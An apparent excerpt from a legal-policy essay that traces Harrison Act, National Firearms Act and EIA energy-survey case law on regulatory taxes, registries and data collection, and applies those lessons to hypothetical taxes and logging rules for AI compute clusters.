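The Act (*Public Acts of the Sixty-Third Congress*, 1914) covered anyone who produced, imported, sold, dispensed or gave away opium, coca leaves or drugs made from them, such as morphine, heroin and cocaine. From 1 March 1915, each had to register a name and place of business with the local tax collector and pay $1 a year. The Act did not empower the collector to refuse applicants, so on paper it was closer to a registration system than a licensing one.

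A registered person who wanted to buy drugs also needed an official order form. The collector sold the forms for no more than $1 per hundred, stamped the buyer's name on each, and recorded how many each person bought.

A pharmacist ordering morphine from a wholesaler would fill in a form, send the wholesaler the original and keep a duplicate. Both had to keep their copies for two years and show them on request to inspectors, who could check one against the other.

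The collector could also demand a sworn return, covering up to the previous three months, that listed the quantity of drugs the person had received, the suppliers, the amount from each and the dates. The Act combined continuous record-keeping with reports on demand, so the government did not have to process a report of every sale.

Doctors, dentists and vets had to register and pay the tax, but they did not need an order form from a patient. They could dispense drugs "in the course of [their] professional practice only". They had to record the amount, the date and the patient's name and address, unless they were attending the patient in person. A pharmacist could fill a registered doctor's prescription and had to keep it for two years. The Act did not define professional practice or say whether it included supplying drugs to someone who was addicted.

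The Act exempted some remedies if they contained only small amounts of a drug, such as a quarter of a grain (about 16 milligrams) of morphine per ounce. For all other products, breaking any of the Act's requirements carried a penalty of up to five years in prison, a $2,000 fine or both.

The rules on sharing records suggest that Congress had more than revenue in mind. State and city officials who enforced drug laws could inspect the order forms, prescriptions and returns, and could buy certified copies of the returns. Anyone who disclosed the information for other purposes could go to prison. However, anyone could buy the list of registered taxpayers for $1 per hundred names.

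### The first limit: *Jin Fuey Moy*

The government first tried to use the Act against people who possessed drugs. In *United States v. Jin Fuey Moy* (1916), prosecutors charged a Pennsylvania doctor with conspiring to put just under four grams of morphine in the possession of Willie Martin, an addicted man who had not registered. Section 8 of the Act made it a crime for "any person" who had not registered and paid the tax to possess the drugs.

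The government told the Supreme Court that Congress had made the Act look like a tax to give it "a coating of constitutionality". It argued that the law was in substance a police measure that carried out the Hague convention, and that section 8 applied to everyone. This argument was risky because it conceded that the tax was partly a disguise.

Justice Holmes, writing for the Court over two dissents, rejected a broader reading of "any person" and limited the phrase to people whom the Act required to register. He reasoned that a federal ban on possessing opium produced within a state would raise the gravest doubts about Congress's power, and that a very large proportion of citizens probably had some preparation of opium at home. The law might have a moral aim, Holmes wrote, but it could pursue that aim only within the limits of a revenue measure.

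Four years later, the Court upheld a federal law on migratory birds because it carried out a treaty. That argument was weaker for the Harrison Act because the Act did not claim to carry out a treaty and the convention did not require the ban on possession. After *Jin Fuey Moy*, prosecutors could not charge addicted people merely for having drugs, so they concentrated on the doctors and pharmacists who supplied them.

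### Doctors who supplied addicted patients: *Doremus* and *Webb*

On 3 March 1919, the Court decided two cases about such doctors, both by 5 votes to 4. The first, *United States v. Doremus*, was about whether the order-form rules were constitutional. A Texas doctor had registered and paid the $1 tax. According to the indictment, he then supplied 500 heroin tablets without an order form to a man he knew was addicted, and did not do so to treat any disease. The trial judge dismissed the charges because he thought the rules invaded the states' police power.

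The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Day wrote that a provision needed only "some reasonable relation" to the power to tax, and that judges should not examine Congress's other motives. The order forms kept the trade "aboveboard" and made untaxed sales harder. Ameris might have sold some of the 500 tablets, which would have made him an unregistered dealer who paid no tax. Chief Justice White and three other justices thought Congress was merely trying to use a power that belonged to the states.

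Day's argument is reasonable for a large supply of tablets, which a buyer might resell. It is weaker for a single dose that a patient takes in the doctor's office, because nothing is left to sell.

The second case, *Webb v. United States*, was about what counted as a prescription. Webb, a doctor in Memphis, charged 50 cents for each morphine prescription and let his customers choose the amount. Goldbaum, a pharmacist, filled more than 4,000 of them in 11 months and bought 30 times as much morphine as the average pharmacist whose general business was larger. Webb gave one customer from another state ten prescriptions at once, each under a different false name.

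These facts looked like drug dealing, but the lower court asked the much broader question of whether an order for morphine was a prescription if the doctor meant to keep an addicted person comfortable rather than cure the addiction. The Supreme Court replied that calling it one would be "so plain a perversion of meaning" that the point needed no discussion. It did not explain how keeping a patient comfortable this way would reduce the government's tax revenue.

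*Webb* also shows how useful the records could be to prosecutors. Goldbaum had registered, paid the tax and kept every record the law required. The forms and prescriptions in his files could show how much morphine he bought and whose prescriptions he filled.

### Honest doctors: *Behrman*

In 1920, the Court upheld a conviction of Jin Fuey Moy, the doctor who had won in 1916. He had worked with a pharmacist and charged a fixed sum for each dram he prescribed, so he, like Webb, was easy to portray as a dealer. Prosecutors then brought a case to establish whether the government had to prove that a doctor was acting dishonestly.

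In *United States v. Behrman* (1922), the defendant, a New York doctor, had given an addicted man, Willie King, prescriptions for 150 grains of heroin, 360 of morphine and 210 of cocaine, which the Court estimated at more than 3,000 ordinary doses. King was to take the drugs himself over several days. The government did not allege bad faith in the indictment, and its lawyers accepted that Behrman honestly believed his method would cure King.

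The Court ruled 6 to 3 that the charge was valid anyway. Justice Day accepted that a doctor might lawfully prescribe one dose or even several, but he thought so large a supply could only gratify King's addiction or end up with other people.

Holmes dissented, joined by Justices Brandeis and McReynolds. He argued that the Act's words allowed any prescription a doctor gave honestly and in the course of practice, however foolish the treatment. He thought it wrong to create a crime "without a word of warning" because judges believed the doctor had trusted his patient too much. The government could have accused Behrman of bad faith and let a jury decide, but it chose not to.

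Holmes had the better reading of the text. The majority's decision in *Behrman* also let prosecutors use the same form of indictment against other doctors without alleging dishonesty, and they could cite the case even when the quantities were far smaller.

### *Drexel Furniture* and the line between a tax and a penalty

Seven weeks after *Behrman*, the Court struck down a different tax in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922). Congress had first tried to limit child labour by banning goods made with it from interstate commerce, but the Court rejected that law in 1918. The following year, Congress imposed the tax, which took 10% of the annual net profits of factories, mines and other workplaces that employed children below certain ages or for too many hours.

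A tax collector charged the Drexel Furniture Company, in North Carolina, $6,312.79 because a boy under 14 had worked in its factory in 1919. The company paid under protest, sued, and won by 8 votes to 1. Justice Clarke dissented without giving an opinion, according to *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co*, an encyclopedia entry on the case.

Chief Justice Taft listed several features that made the charge a penalty. A company owed it only if it departed from detailed rules on employing children. The company paid the same share of its profits whether it employed one child for a day or 500 for a year. An employer who did not know that a child was too young owed nothing, although knowledge usually affects guilt, not tax liability. Both the Treasury and the Department of Labor could carry out inspections.

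The Harrison Act differed on each point. Everyone in the drug trade owed the dollar, whether or not they followed the rules or knew the law. Tax officials sold the forms and collected the money, although state officials could also see the records. The government punished violations separately, with a fine or prison, rather than by raising the tax.

Most importantly, the Harrison Act imposed a tax that its records could help collect. An order form might reveal an unregistered dealer who owed the one-dollar tax. The child labour law taxed only employers who broke its labour rules, so its inspections could find no one else who owed tax.

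The difference is much less convincing as an account of what Congress wanted. The original Act set aside $150,000 for enforcement, so 150,000 people would have had to register at $1 each to cover it. Taft wrote that a court would have to be blind not to see the purpose of the child labour tax, and much the same could be said of a one-dollar tax backed by a five-year prison sentence.

In 1926, the Court itself remarked in another narcotics case that *Drexel Furniture* and other recent rulings might require it to reconsider *Doremus*. The later law is more favourable to Congress. *The Federal Taxing Power* (Ball, 2020), a primer for Congress, describes the rulings against regulatory taxes as a few exceptions from the 1920s and 1930s. It explains that courts ask whether a charge resembles a traditional tax and whether it punishes someone for an unlawful act or omission.

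### *Linder* limits the Act and *Nigro* upholds it

In *Linder v. United States* (1925), the Court was much more sympathetic to doctors than it had been in earlier cases. Charles Linder, a doctor in Spokane, Washington, had given Ida Casey one tablet of morphine and three of cocaine. The trial judge told the jury to acquit Linder if he honestly believed that Casey had stomach cancer or an ulcer and wanted to relieve her pain, but to find him guilty if he was satisfying her craving. The jury convicted him.

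The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, unanimously according to *Supreme Court* (2011), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Justice McReynolds wrote that direct control of medical practice was "beyond the power of the Federal Government". A tax law could affect medicine only as far as was reasonably necessary to collect the tax, and Casey was unlikely to sell four tablets.

McReynolds described addicted people as "diseased and proper subjects" for treatment. The Act did not mention them or tell doctors how to treat them. McReynolds limited *Webb* to a doctor and pharmacist who sold large quantities under the guise of medicine, and *Behrman* to the enormous prescriptions in that case. A doctor who acted honestly and by fair medical standards could give an addicted patient moderate amounts to take at home.

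This ruling applied the revenue theory consistently. If the record-keeping requirements and restrictions were lawful because they protected a tax, the restrictions could not prohibit treatment that posed no real risk to the tax.

The last major case, *Nigro v. United States* (1928), concerned the order-form rule rather than a doctor's judgement. A court had sentenced Frank Nigro to five years in prison for selling an ounce of morphine without an order form. Prosecutors had not alleged that he was registered, and he argued that the rule applied only to people who had to register and pay the tax.

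The Court rejected this 6 to 3. Taft reasoned that requiring a form for every sale would make it harder for illegal sellers to do business, and that inspectors would know at once that something was wrong if a form was missing. Drugs were easy to hide in small packages, so the government needed more than a list of registered dealers to find people who had not paid the tax.

McReynolds pointed out in dissent that Nigro's customer could not have obtained an order form, because the Treasury sold the forms only to registered people. In his view, requiring a document the buyer could not get amounted to banning the sale. He warned that Congress could use the same method to decide who might buy cigars, diamonds or silk.

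Taft agreed that the Act had to be a tax, "for otherwise it would be no law at all". But Congress had strengthened the tax in February 1919, a week before the *Doremus* decision, which concerned the original tax. Manufacturers and importers now paid $24 a year, wholesalers $12, retailers $6 and doctors $3. Each ounce of the drugs also needed a one-cent tax stamp. The tax raised about $1 million a year and had brought in nearly $9 million since the increase.

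The majority treated this revenue as proof that the Act was not a pretext. Congress had therefore repaired a constitutional weakness by raising the tax, without removing any of the Act's record-keeping requirements or restrictions.

### How the Treasury turned records into a ban

After *Webb*, Treasury officials treated it as a crime for a doctor to maintain an addicted patient on a steady dose, although the courts had not yet settled what professional practice meant. The officials knew that many patients would suddenly lose their supply, so in 1919 they encouraged cities to open clinics as a temporary measure.

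Historians usually count about 40 of these clinics. The largest, in New York, registered around 7,500 people in less than a year. Some clinics gradually reduced patients' doses, while others kept them steady. Treasury officials soon decided that the clinics were prolonging addiction and pressed them to close. Most had shut by the end of 1921, although one in Shreveport, Louisiana, lasted until 1923. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the clinics were lawful. Doctors risked up to five years in prison, so a warning from a federal agent was probably enough to make them stop.

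The number of prosecutions is harder to establish. By a widely repeated estimate, the government charged 25,000 doctors between 1914 and 1938, and about 3,000 went to prison. This estimate warrants caution because a charge under the Act could be for a missing form as well as for providing drugs to an addicted patient. Figures on the federal prison population are more reliable. By the late 1920s, people convicted of narcotics offences made up about a third of federal prisoners.

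*Linder* should have changed this but had little effect on practice. For decades after, the Treasury's regulations repeated the language of *Webb*, under which an order meant to keep an addicted person comfortable was not a prescription. *Linder* also made each case depend on its facts, so a doctor could learn whether a particular treatment was lawful only by risking a trial, which few were willing to do.

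Historians disagree about how far this departed from what Congress intended in 1914. The sociologist Alfred Lindesmith, in *The Addict and the Law* (1965), argued that Congress wanted to bring the trade into the open and leave the treatment of addicted people to doctors, and that officials largely created the later policy themselves. Edward Brecher, in *Licit and Illicit Drugs* (1972), doubted that any legislator realised in 1914 that the Act would become a prohibition law. Musto places more emphasis on reformers who wanted from the start to end non-medical use, and on the compromises they made with doctors and pharmacists to get a bill through Congress.

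The Act's text fits Lindesmith's view better, since it exempts doctors in broad terms and does not mention addiction. But Musto's account better explains the harsh penalties and the ban on possession, which seem excessive for a law that only required record-keeping. Congress may well have agreed on the phrase "professional practice" because each side could read it differently. Congress also kept the phrase when it amended the Act in 1919 and did not intervene when the clinics closed.

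### A tax on compute providers

Congress could use the same method on compute providers by charging them a small tax for each hour they rent out a chip. At one cent an hour, the 29-day run on 100,000 chips described earlier would owe about $696,000, or 0.5% of its rental cost. To calculate the tax, a provider would have to record how many chips each customer rented and for how long, and inspectors could ask to see those records. The tax would be safest if every large provider owed it. A charge only on providers that served developers without a safety plan would look more like the one in *Drexel Furniture*. The Harrison Act affected thousands of doctors working alone, whereas a compute tax would fall on a few wealthy firms that could afford to challenge an official's interpretation. Those firms could also turn away a customer without leaving a patient in withdrawal, as a doctor might. Congress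 has a much wider commerce power today, so it could require the records openly, without a tax. If it did use a tax, the main lesson from the Harrison Act would be to define the exemptions precisely, since an exemption for "legitimate research", for example, could let officials decide which research was legitimate.

### The Controlled Substances Act

In 1970, Congress replaced the narcotics tax with the Controlled Substances Act, which rests on the power to regulate commerce. Congress found that drugs made and sold within one state contribute to the interstate trade, and that officials can't reliably tell them apart from drugs sold across state lines. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning about home-grown cannabis in *Raich*.

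No court had forced Congress to abandon the Harrison tax, although a 1969 ruling had badly weakened the separate federal tax on marijuana. By 1970, the commerce power had grown so much that Congress no longer had to justify drug rules as revenue measures. It could also regulate possession directly, a power Holmes had seriously doubted in 1916. The new Act made it a federal crime to possess a controlled drug without a valid prescription or other authorisation.

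Registration also became much closer to a licence, because the Attorney General could refuse or revoke it on grounds set by Congress. The law sorted drugs into five schedules according to their medical use and potential for abuse, and officials could add new drugs by regulation. The Justice Department had already taken over drug enforcement from the Treasury in 1968.

Much of the older system survived. Doctors and dealers still had to register, and dealers still had to keep records for two years and use official order forms for the most tightly controlled drugs. Congress also required manufacturers and distributors to regularly report their transactions in certain drugs, whereas the Harrison Act had relied more on inspections and returns on demand.

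The dispute about professional practice also continued under the Controlled Substances Act. In *United States v. Moore* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the government could prosecute a registered doctor who prescribed methadone far outside normal practice. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), it ruled 6 to 3 that the Attorney General could not use the Act to stop doctors from prescribing drugs for assisted suicide where state law allowed it, because Congress had not meant to regulate medicine generally. The argument resembled the one in *Linder*, but it rested on Congress's intent rather than the limits of its constitutional power.

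In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Court came close to the position Holmes took in *Behrman* a century earlier. It held that once a doctor shows that he was authorised to prescribe, the government must prove that he knew or intended that a particular prescription was unauthorised.

The restriction on treating addiction outlasted the tax by decades. In 1974, Congress created a separate registration for doctors who used narcotics to maintain addicted patients, and in 2000 it let qualified doctors prescribe certain drugs for addiction from their offices under a special waiver. It ended the waiver requirement for buprenorphine in 2022. Patients who took methadone for addiction generally still had to get it from a specially registered programme.

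## The National Firearms Act: a registry whose tax fell to zero

Twenty years after the Harrison Act, Congress used a tax to control guns in much the same way. The National Firearms Act of 1934 put a $200 tax on dealings in certain weapons and set up a federal registry to help collect it. The Supreme Court upheld the Act as a tax in 1937. In 1968, it found that registration forced some gun owners to confess to a crime, and Congress had to rewrite the rules. In 2025, Congress cut the tax to zero for most of these weapons but kept the registry. In August 2026, a federal judge in Texas ruled that the registry was invalid without the tax.

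### What the Act taxed and recorded

Congress passed the Act in response to the gang violence of Prohibition. It covers machine guns, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, silencers, and a miscellaneous group called "any other weapons", which includes pen guns. In 1968, Congress added "destructive devices" such as grenades. The Act does not cover ordinary handguns.

Importers, manufacturers and dealers pay a yearly occupational tax, now $500 or $1,000. The Act also taxed the making or transfer of each weapon, usually at $200. In the 1930s, $200 was a severe charge, worth about $5,000 in today's money according to the 2026 *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. Congress intended the tax to make the weapons too expensive to buy.

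In practice, the modern Act's tax procedure works much like a licence. Before transferring a weapon, a seller applies to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), giving the weapon's serial number and the buyer's address, photograph and fingerprints. The buyer must wait for approval, and ATF then enters the weapon and its new owner in a central registry. Anyone who possesses an unregistered weapon can go to prison for up to ten years.

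### Taxes meant to deter: *Sonzinsky* and *Kahriger*

Max Sonzinsky, a dealer in Illinois, challenged his conviction for failing to pay the yearly dealers' tax, then $200. He argued that the tax was really a penalty meant to suppress the trade. In *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this. Justice Stone reasoned that every tax discourages what it taxes to some extent, and that judges should not look for Congress's hidden motives. Unlike the child labour tax in *Drexel Furniture*, this tax did not depend on whether the taxpayer had broken a set of detailed rules. The Court called the dealers' duty to register "obviously supportable as in aid of a revenue purpose".

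The Court noted that the tax raised some revenue, though very little. In 1934, 27 dealers paid a total of $5,400, and in 1935, 22 dealers paid $4,400. The case concerned only the dealers' tax. Stone treated the transfer tax as a separate tax that the government could collect independently, a distinction that mattered again 89 years later.

*United States v. Kahriger* (1953) concerned a federal tax on gambling. Anyone in the business of taking bets had to register and pay $50 a year plus 10% of the money wagered. The Court upheld the yearly tax and the registration requirement by 6 votes to 3. It pointed out that the gambling taxes had raised about $4.4 million, compared with $28,911 from the firearms taxes. It would object only to provisions "extraneous to any tax need", and collecting a tax requires the taxpayer's name and address.

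Kahriger also argued that registering would mean admitting to a crime, since nearly every state banned gambling. The majority answered that the right against self-incrimination covers only past acts, and that he could avoid registering by not taking bets in the future. The Court overruled this part of the decision 15 years later.

### When registering means confessing

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. On 29 January 1968, the Supreme Court applied this protection in three registration and tax cases, each decided 7 to 1.

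In *Marchetti v. United States*, the defendant had not registered as a gambler in Connecticut, which banned most gambling. If he had registered, federal law would have required tax officials to give his name to local prosecutors who asked for it. In *Grosso v. United States*, the defendant had not paid the 10% tax, which required a return about his gambling business. The Court held that people in this position could not be punished if they claimed the privilege against self-incrimination. It overruled *Kahriger* on that point but left the tax valid.

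Justice Harlan stressed that these duties targeted a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities" and created a real risk of prosecution. An ordinary income tax return, which most adults file, does neither. The government proposed that gamblers still register but that prosecutors be barred from using their answers. The Court declined to impose that limit because Congress had evidently wanted prosecutors to have the information.

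The third case, *Haynes v. United States*, was about a sawn-off shotgun. At the time, the National Firearms Act required anyone who possessed a covered weapon to register it, unless they had made or acquired it in compliance with the Act. The duty therefore fell mainly on people who had already broken the law. Haynes could not be guilty of failing to register, because registering would have amounted to a confession.

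The following year, the Court extended this reasoning to drugs in *Leary v. United States*. Customs officers had found marijuana in Timothy Leary's car. Under the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937, an unregistered buyer had to fill in an order form and pay a tax of $100 an ounce. Because state police could inspect the form and possession was a crime in every state, the Court reversed Leary's conviction for failing to pay.

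### How Congress repaired the firearms registry

Congress rewrote the National Firearms Act in October 1968, nine months after *Haynes*. The new version moved the duty to register from the person holding a weapon to whoever made, imported or transferred it, so someone who already had an illegal weapon no longer had to report it. Existing owners could register during a one-month amnesty without incriminating themselves.

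Congress also added section 5848, which bars the government from using the information an individual files as evidence of that person's earlier or simultaneous crimes, with an exception for false statements. This restriction was close to the compromise that the Court had refused to write into the gambling law.

In *United States v. Freed* (1971), two people charged with possessing unregistered hand grenades argued that the new system still violated the Fifth Amendment. The Court disagreed, relying on section 5848 and the government's assurance that it did not share registry information with other authorities. The defendants also feared the records could be used against them in future cases, but Justice Douglas replied that the Constitution provides no "insulation for a career of crime about to be launched".

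Congress had saved the registry by making it less useful to prosecutors. In 1974, it took a similar approach to the gambling taxes, restricting how officials could use the information.

### The tax test in *NFIB v. Sebelius*

The leading modern case on what counts as a tax is *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), a challenge to the Affordable Care Act. The government's Commerce Clause argument failed, but five justices held that the payment owed by people without insurance was a valid tax, even though it was labeled a "penalty" in the statute.

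Chief Justice Roberts noted that people made the payment to the Treasury with their tax returns, that the amount depended partly on income, and that the Internal Revenue Service collected it. The government expected it to raise about $4 billion a year by 2017. Roberts wrote that a tax must produce "at least some revenue".

He then asked whether the payment was a punishment, checking it for the features that had led the Court to strike down the child labour tax. For most people it would be far less than the price of insurance, and by law it could never be more. It did not depend on whether someone knew they were breaking a rule, and the service could not bring criminal charges to collect it. Someone who chose to pay instead of buying insurance had done nothing unlawful.

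Congress later cut the payment to zero, starting in 2019. The Fifth Circuit concluded that a payment of zero could not be a tax. The Supreme Court reversed in *California v. Texas* (2021) without deciding whether a tax can have a rate of zero. It held that the challengers lacked standing to sue because an insurance requirement with no penalty did not harm them.

### The tax cut and the lawsuits

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to take silencers and some short-barrelled guns out of the National Firearms Act. They used a budget bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority but must generally stick to spending and revenue. The Senate's parliamentarian objected to removing the registration rules, so the final law cut only the tax. On 1 January 2026, the making and transfer taxes fell to zero for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and "any other weapons". They stayed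 at $200 for machine guns and destructive devices.

The Silencer Shop Foundation, a Texas nonprofit, and other plaintiffs sued on 4 July 2025, the day President Trump signed the law. Their side eventually included gun manufacturers, owners' associations and 15 states. The plaintiffs in a second Texas case, *Jensen v. ATF*, made nearly the same claims, and the court combined the two cases. Unlike the uninsured in *California v. Texas*, these plaintiffs faced prison if they ignored the rules, so they could show harm.

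They argued that Congress had justified the registry as a way of collecting a tax, and that there was no longer a tax to collect. They also raised the Second Amendment right to bear arms.

The government replied that the registry still helped it collect the occupational tax on gun businesses, and that Congress could regulate the weapons under the commerce power in any case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Amendment Roundup* (2025), which criticizes these replies, applies the first to the federal tax on makers of fishing equipment. By the same logic, Congress could require official approval for every sale of a used fishing rod, to check that the manufacturer had paid the tax.

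### The Texas ruling

Judge James Wesley Hendrix ruled for the plaintiffs on 5 August 2026. He held that, for the four untaxed groups of weapons, the registration and approval rules exceeded Congress's powers. He did not decide the Second Amendment claims.

He found little connection between the registry and the occupational tax, because gun businesses register separately for that tax. The government submitted evidence that ATF used transfer applications to spot people who were dealing without paying. In 2025, it rejected 691 applications over problems with the occupational tax. But owners transferred 2,195,034 weapons covered by the Act that year, so even if every rejection involved unpaid tax, the share was:

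691 ÷ 2,195,034 = 0.03%

Hendrix also counted section 5848 against the registry, although that section had saved it in *Freed*. He reasoned that if prosecutors could not use registration information, the registry could not help them prosecute people who evaded the occupational tax. He probably took this point too far, since the section protects only individuals and does not cover crimes they commit after filing.

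Under *Doremus*, a rule needed only "some reasonable relation" to a tax. Earlier in 2026, in *McNutt v. Department of Justice*, a case brought by hobby distillers, the Fifth Circuit required a rule to be "plainly adapted" to the power it served. Hendrix thought the registry failed both tests, but a court outside the Fifth Circuit could apply the looser *Doremus* test and give more weight to the 691 rejections.

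### Can a court substitute the commerce power?

Hendrix accepted that Congress need not name the power it is using, but he thought a court must be able to tell which power Congress relied on. The firearms law is in the tax code, and the disputed provisions do not mention interstate commerce. Two other provisions of the same Act do, which suggested to him that Congress had deliberately left commerce out of the disputed ones. Congress had also passed a separate series of gun laws that expressly rest on the commerce power.

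Hendrix had to deal with an adverse 1994 Fifth Circuit decision, *United States v. Ardoin*. ATF had stopped accepting the tax on new machine guns after Congress banned them in 1986, and a defendant argued that the registration rules had therefore lost their basis. The court answered that the rules could rest on the "preserved, but unused" power to tax or on the commerce power. Hendrix treated the remark about commerce as unnecessary to the decision and superseded by *Lopez*, the 1995 case on guns in schools.

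This is the most debatable part of his ruling. Congress had justified the insurance requirement with findings about commerce, yet the Supreme Court upheld the payment as a tax in *NFIB*. Hendrix answered that the payment at least worked like a tax, whereas nothing in the registration rules pointed to commerce. But a market with 2.2 million transfers a year looks like the kind of economic activity that *Raich* lets Congress regulate. On appeal, the government would have had a respectable argument for sales and a weaker one for simple possession.

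### From one court to the whole country

Hendrix rejected a nationwide injunction because of *Trump v. CASA*. His order protected only the plaintiffs, their members, and customers dealing with the plaintiff businesses or with business members of the plaintiff associations. Because the order also covered future members, others could gain protection by joining an association. Basic membership in one plaintiff, Gun Owners of America, cost $25, CBS News' *DOJ says it won't enforce provisions of 1934 firearms law* reported.

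Hendrix gave the government a week to seek a delay. It did not ask for one, according to WXXI News' *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Daines (2026), members of Congress urged the Justice Department not to appeal. Many of the department's lawyers recommended an appeal, CBS News reported, but President Trump ordered the department not to file one.

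On 9 October 2026, ATF announced that it would stop enforcing the approval and registration rules for the four groups of weapons nationwide. National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations* reports that ATF presented this as a choice about enforcement and did not concede that the ruling required it for anyone but the plaintiffs. The occupational taxes still apply, as do background checks on sales by licensed dealers.

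About 15 states have laws that rely on federal registration, according to KSAT's *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026). Wisconsin, for example, bans silencers but exempts owners who comply with the federal rules, as PJ Media's *Trump’s DOJ Takes a Texas Gun-Rights Ruling Nationwide* (2026) explains. ATF therefore still processes applications from people who want to register.

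The statute has not changed, so a later administration could start enforcing it again where the injunction does not apply. Everytown, a gun-control group, objects that the administration is choosing which gun laws to enforce. In *Working Families Tax Cuts Delivers a Massive Win for the Second Amendment*, Smith (2026), a Missouri congressman who says he wrote the 2025 law, credits the tax cut with undermining the registry.

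Two similar cases, *Brown v. ATF* in Missouri and *Roberts v. ATF* in Kentucky, were pending when Hendrix ruled. Neither is known to have been decided, so his is the only known ruling on the zero-rate registry. As a district court decision, it does not bind other judges.

### A hypothetical tax on large clusters

The following example is the author's own and does not come from any bill. Suppose Congress charged $1,000 a year for each computing cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, the threshold in the 2024 Commerce proposal. The owner would also have to log every training run and file the log with the Treasury. If 15 companies each owned one such cluster, the tax would raise:

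15 × $1,000 = $15,000 a year

This is nearly three times what gun dealers paid in 1934, without adjusting for inflation, and *Sonzinsky* required only some revenue. The log requirement is harder to defend. To collect a flat tax, officials need to know that a cluster exists, how large it is and who owns it, but not what it was used to train. Under the Fifth Circuit's test, the log requirement might fail even while the tax was in force.

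Congress could fix this by taxing use, as in the hourly chip tax described earlier. A cluster at the threshold running at 40% utilisation all year would perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations, so a tax of $80 per 10²⁶ operations would raise about $1,000 from it. The Treasury still would not need to know what each model could do.

The flat $1,000 tax easily passes the test in *NFIB* for whether a tax is really a penalty. Every owner above the threshold would owe it, whether or not they had done anything wrong. At $30,000 a chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, so the tax would not deter anyone from building one.

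**Self-incrimination.** Owning a large cluster is legal, so its owners are not an inherently suspect group like the gamblers in *Marchetti*. Corporations also have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, which removes most of the problem for AI companies. An individual owner might have a claim if Congress banned certain training runs and then required a log that would reveal them. A restriction like section 5848 would address that claim but would make the logs less useful for enforcing the ban.

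A later Congress could set the tax rate at zero but still require the logs. Lost revenue would be little obstacle, since the tax would raise only $15,000 a year. On Hendrix's reasoning, the requirement would then lose its legal basis if Congress had relied on the tax alone. If an administration merely stopped collecting the tax, the rate would remain in the statute, and *Ardoin* suggests that the duty to keep the logs could survive.

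Congress could protect the logging requirement by also basing it on the commerce power from the start. It could put the requirement in a separate section outside the tax code, limit it to clusters used in or affecting interstate commerce, and record its findings about the national market for AI services. That section should then remain valid even if the tax rate fell to zero.

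## Data-centre energy disclosure and tax conditions

If computing clusters were taxed, the Treasury would have a reason to ask how large they are. The government also has a reason to ask because large clusters use so much electricity, and federal officials have had the power to demand energy data from companies since 1974. In early 2024, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics office, used that power to survey cryptocurrency miners, who run warehouses of computers much like AI data centres, but it withdrew the survey within five weeks.

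### The emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners

Bitcoin miners earn money by running specialised computers that compete to add entries to the currency's public ledger. On 24 January 2024, EIA asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal surveys, to approve a mandatory monthly survey of miners' energy use. OMB approved it within days. The survey went to 82 companies, according to Rowe (2024), and the first answers were due on 23 February.

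A letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 as EIA's authority to demand data from major energy consumers. The Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of 1974 lets the government fine businesses that withhold energy information. The maximum fine in early 2024 was $12,937 per violation, according to the Congressional Research Service.

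EIA had difficulty with the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, which requires an agency to get OMB's approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency must normally take public comments for 60 days, then for at least another 30 after it applies to OMB. The process is supposed to take 90 to 120 days but often takes much longer. In an emergency, an agency can skip these steps if the delay would probably harm the public.

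EIA argued that a rising Bitcoin price might encourage more mining during a cold snap, when demand for electricity was already high. The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued on 22 February. According to Baker McKenzie (2024), they replied that miners are among the first customers to cut their power use in a cold snap.

A federal judge in Waco granted a temporary restraining order the next day. EIA had promised not to enforce the survey before 25 March, but the judge noted that the promise did not bind other agencies and that companies would still bear the cost of preparing answers. EIA had estimated that the form would take 30 minutes, while the plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. The US District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024)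 calls the 30-minute estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading". The judge also thought the facts EIA cited fell far short of an emergency.

OMB withdrew its approval three days later. In a settlement on 1 March, EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received and any that arrived later, and to use the ordinary comment procedure for any similar survey.

The judge made a preliminary ruling that EIA had probably misused an emergency shortcut, but he did not hold that it lacked the power to survey miners. The order is therefore weak evidence against energy surveys in general and better evidence of the legal risk of rushing one. An agency that learned of a dangerous training run might have a stronger case for an emergency, but it would still need evidence of likely harm and a realistic estimate of the work involved.

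The Paperwork Reduction Act would also apply to most compute surveys. An agency couldn't safely avoid it by surveying only nine leading developers, because OMB's rules presume that a survey of all or most of an industry meets the Act's threshold of ten respondents.

### What EIA asks of data centres

EIA has been more cautious since then. In March 2026, it began three voluntary pilot studies, in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in these areas and planned to ask each about at least one site.

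An EIA (2026) letter to Senator Warren lists the topics, including annual electricity use, power generated on site, cooling, floor area and "server metrics". It describes the pilots as a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey. The poor response to EIA's earlier voluntary pilot helps explain why the agency wants to require answers.

On 27 November 2026, EIA proposed Form EIA-872, an annual national survey. It would cover every data centre whose computing equipment is designed to draw at least 1 megawatt, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA expects 1,400 responses taking 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours each. That is 17 times its estimate for the miners' form, but far below the roughly 330 hours per company that the Commerce Department expected for its AI survey.

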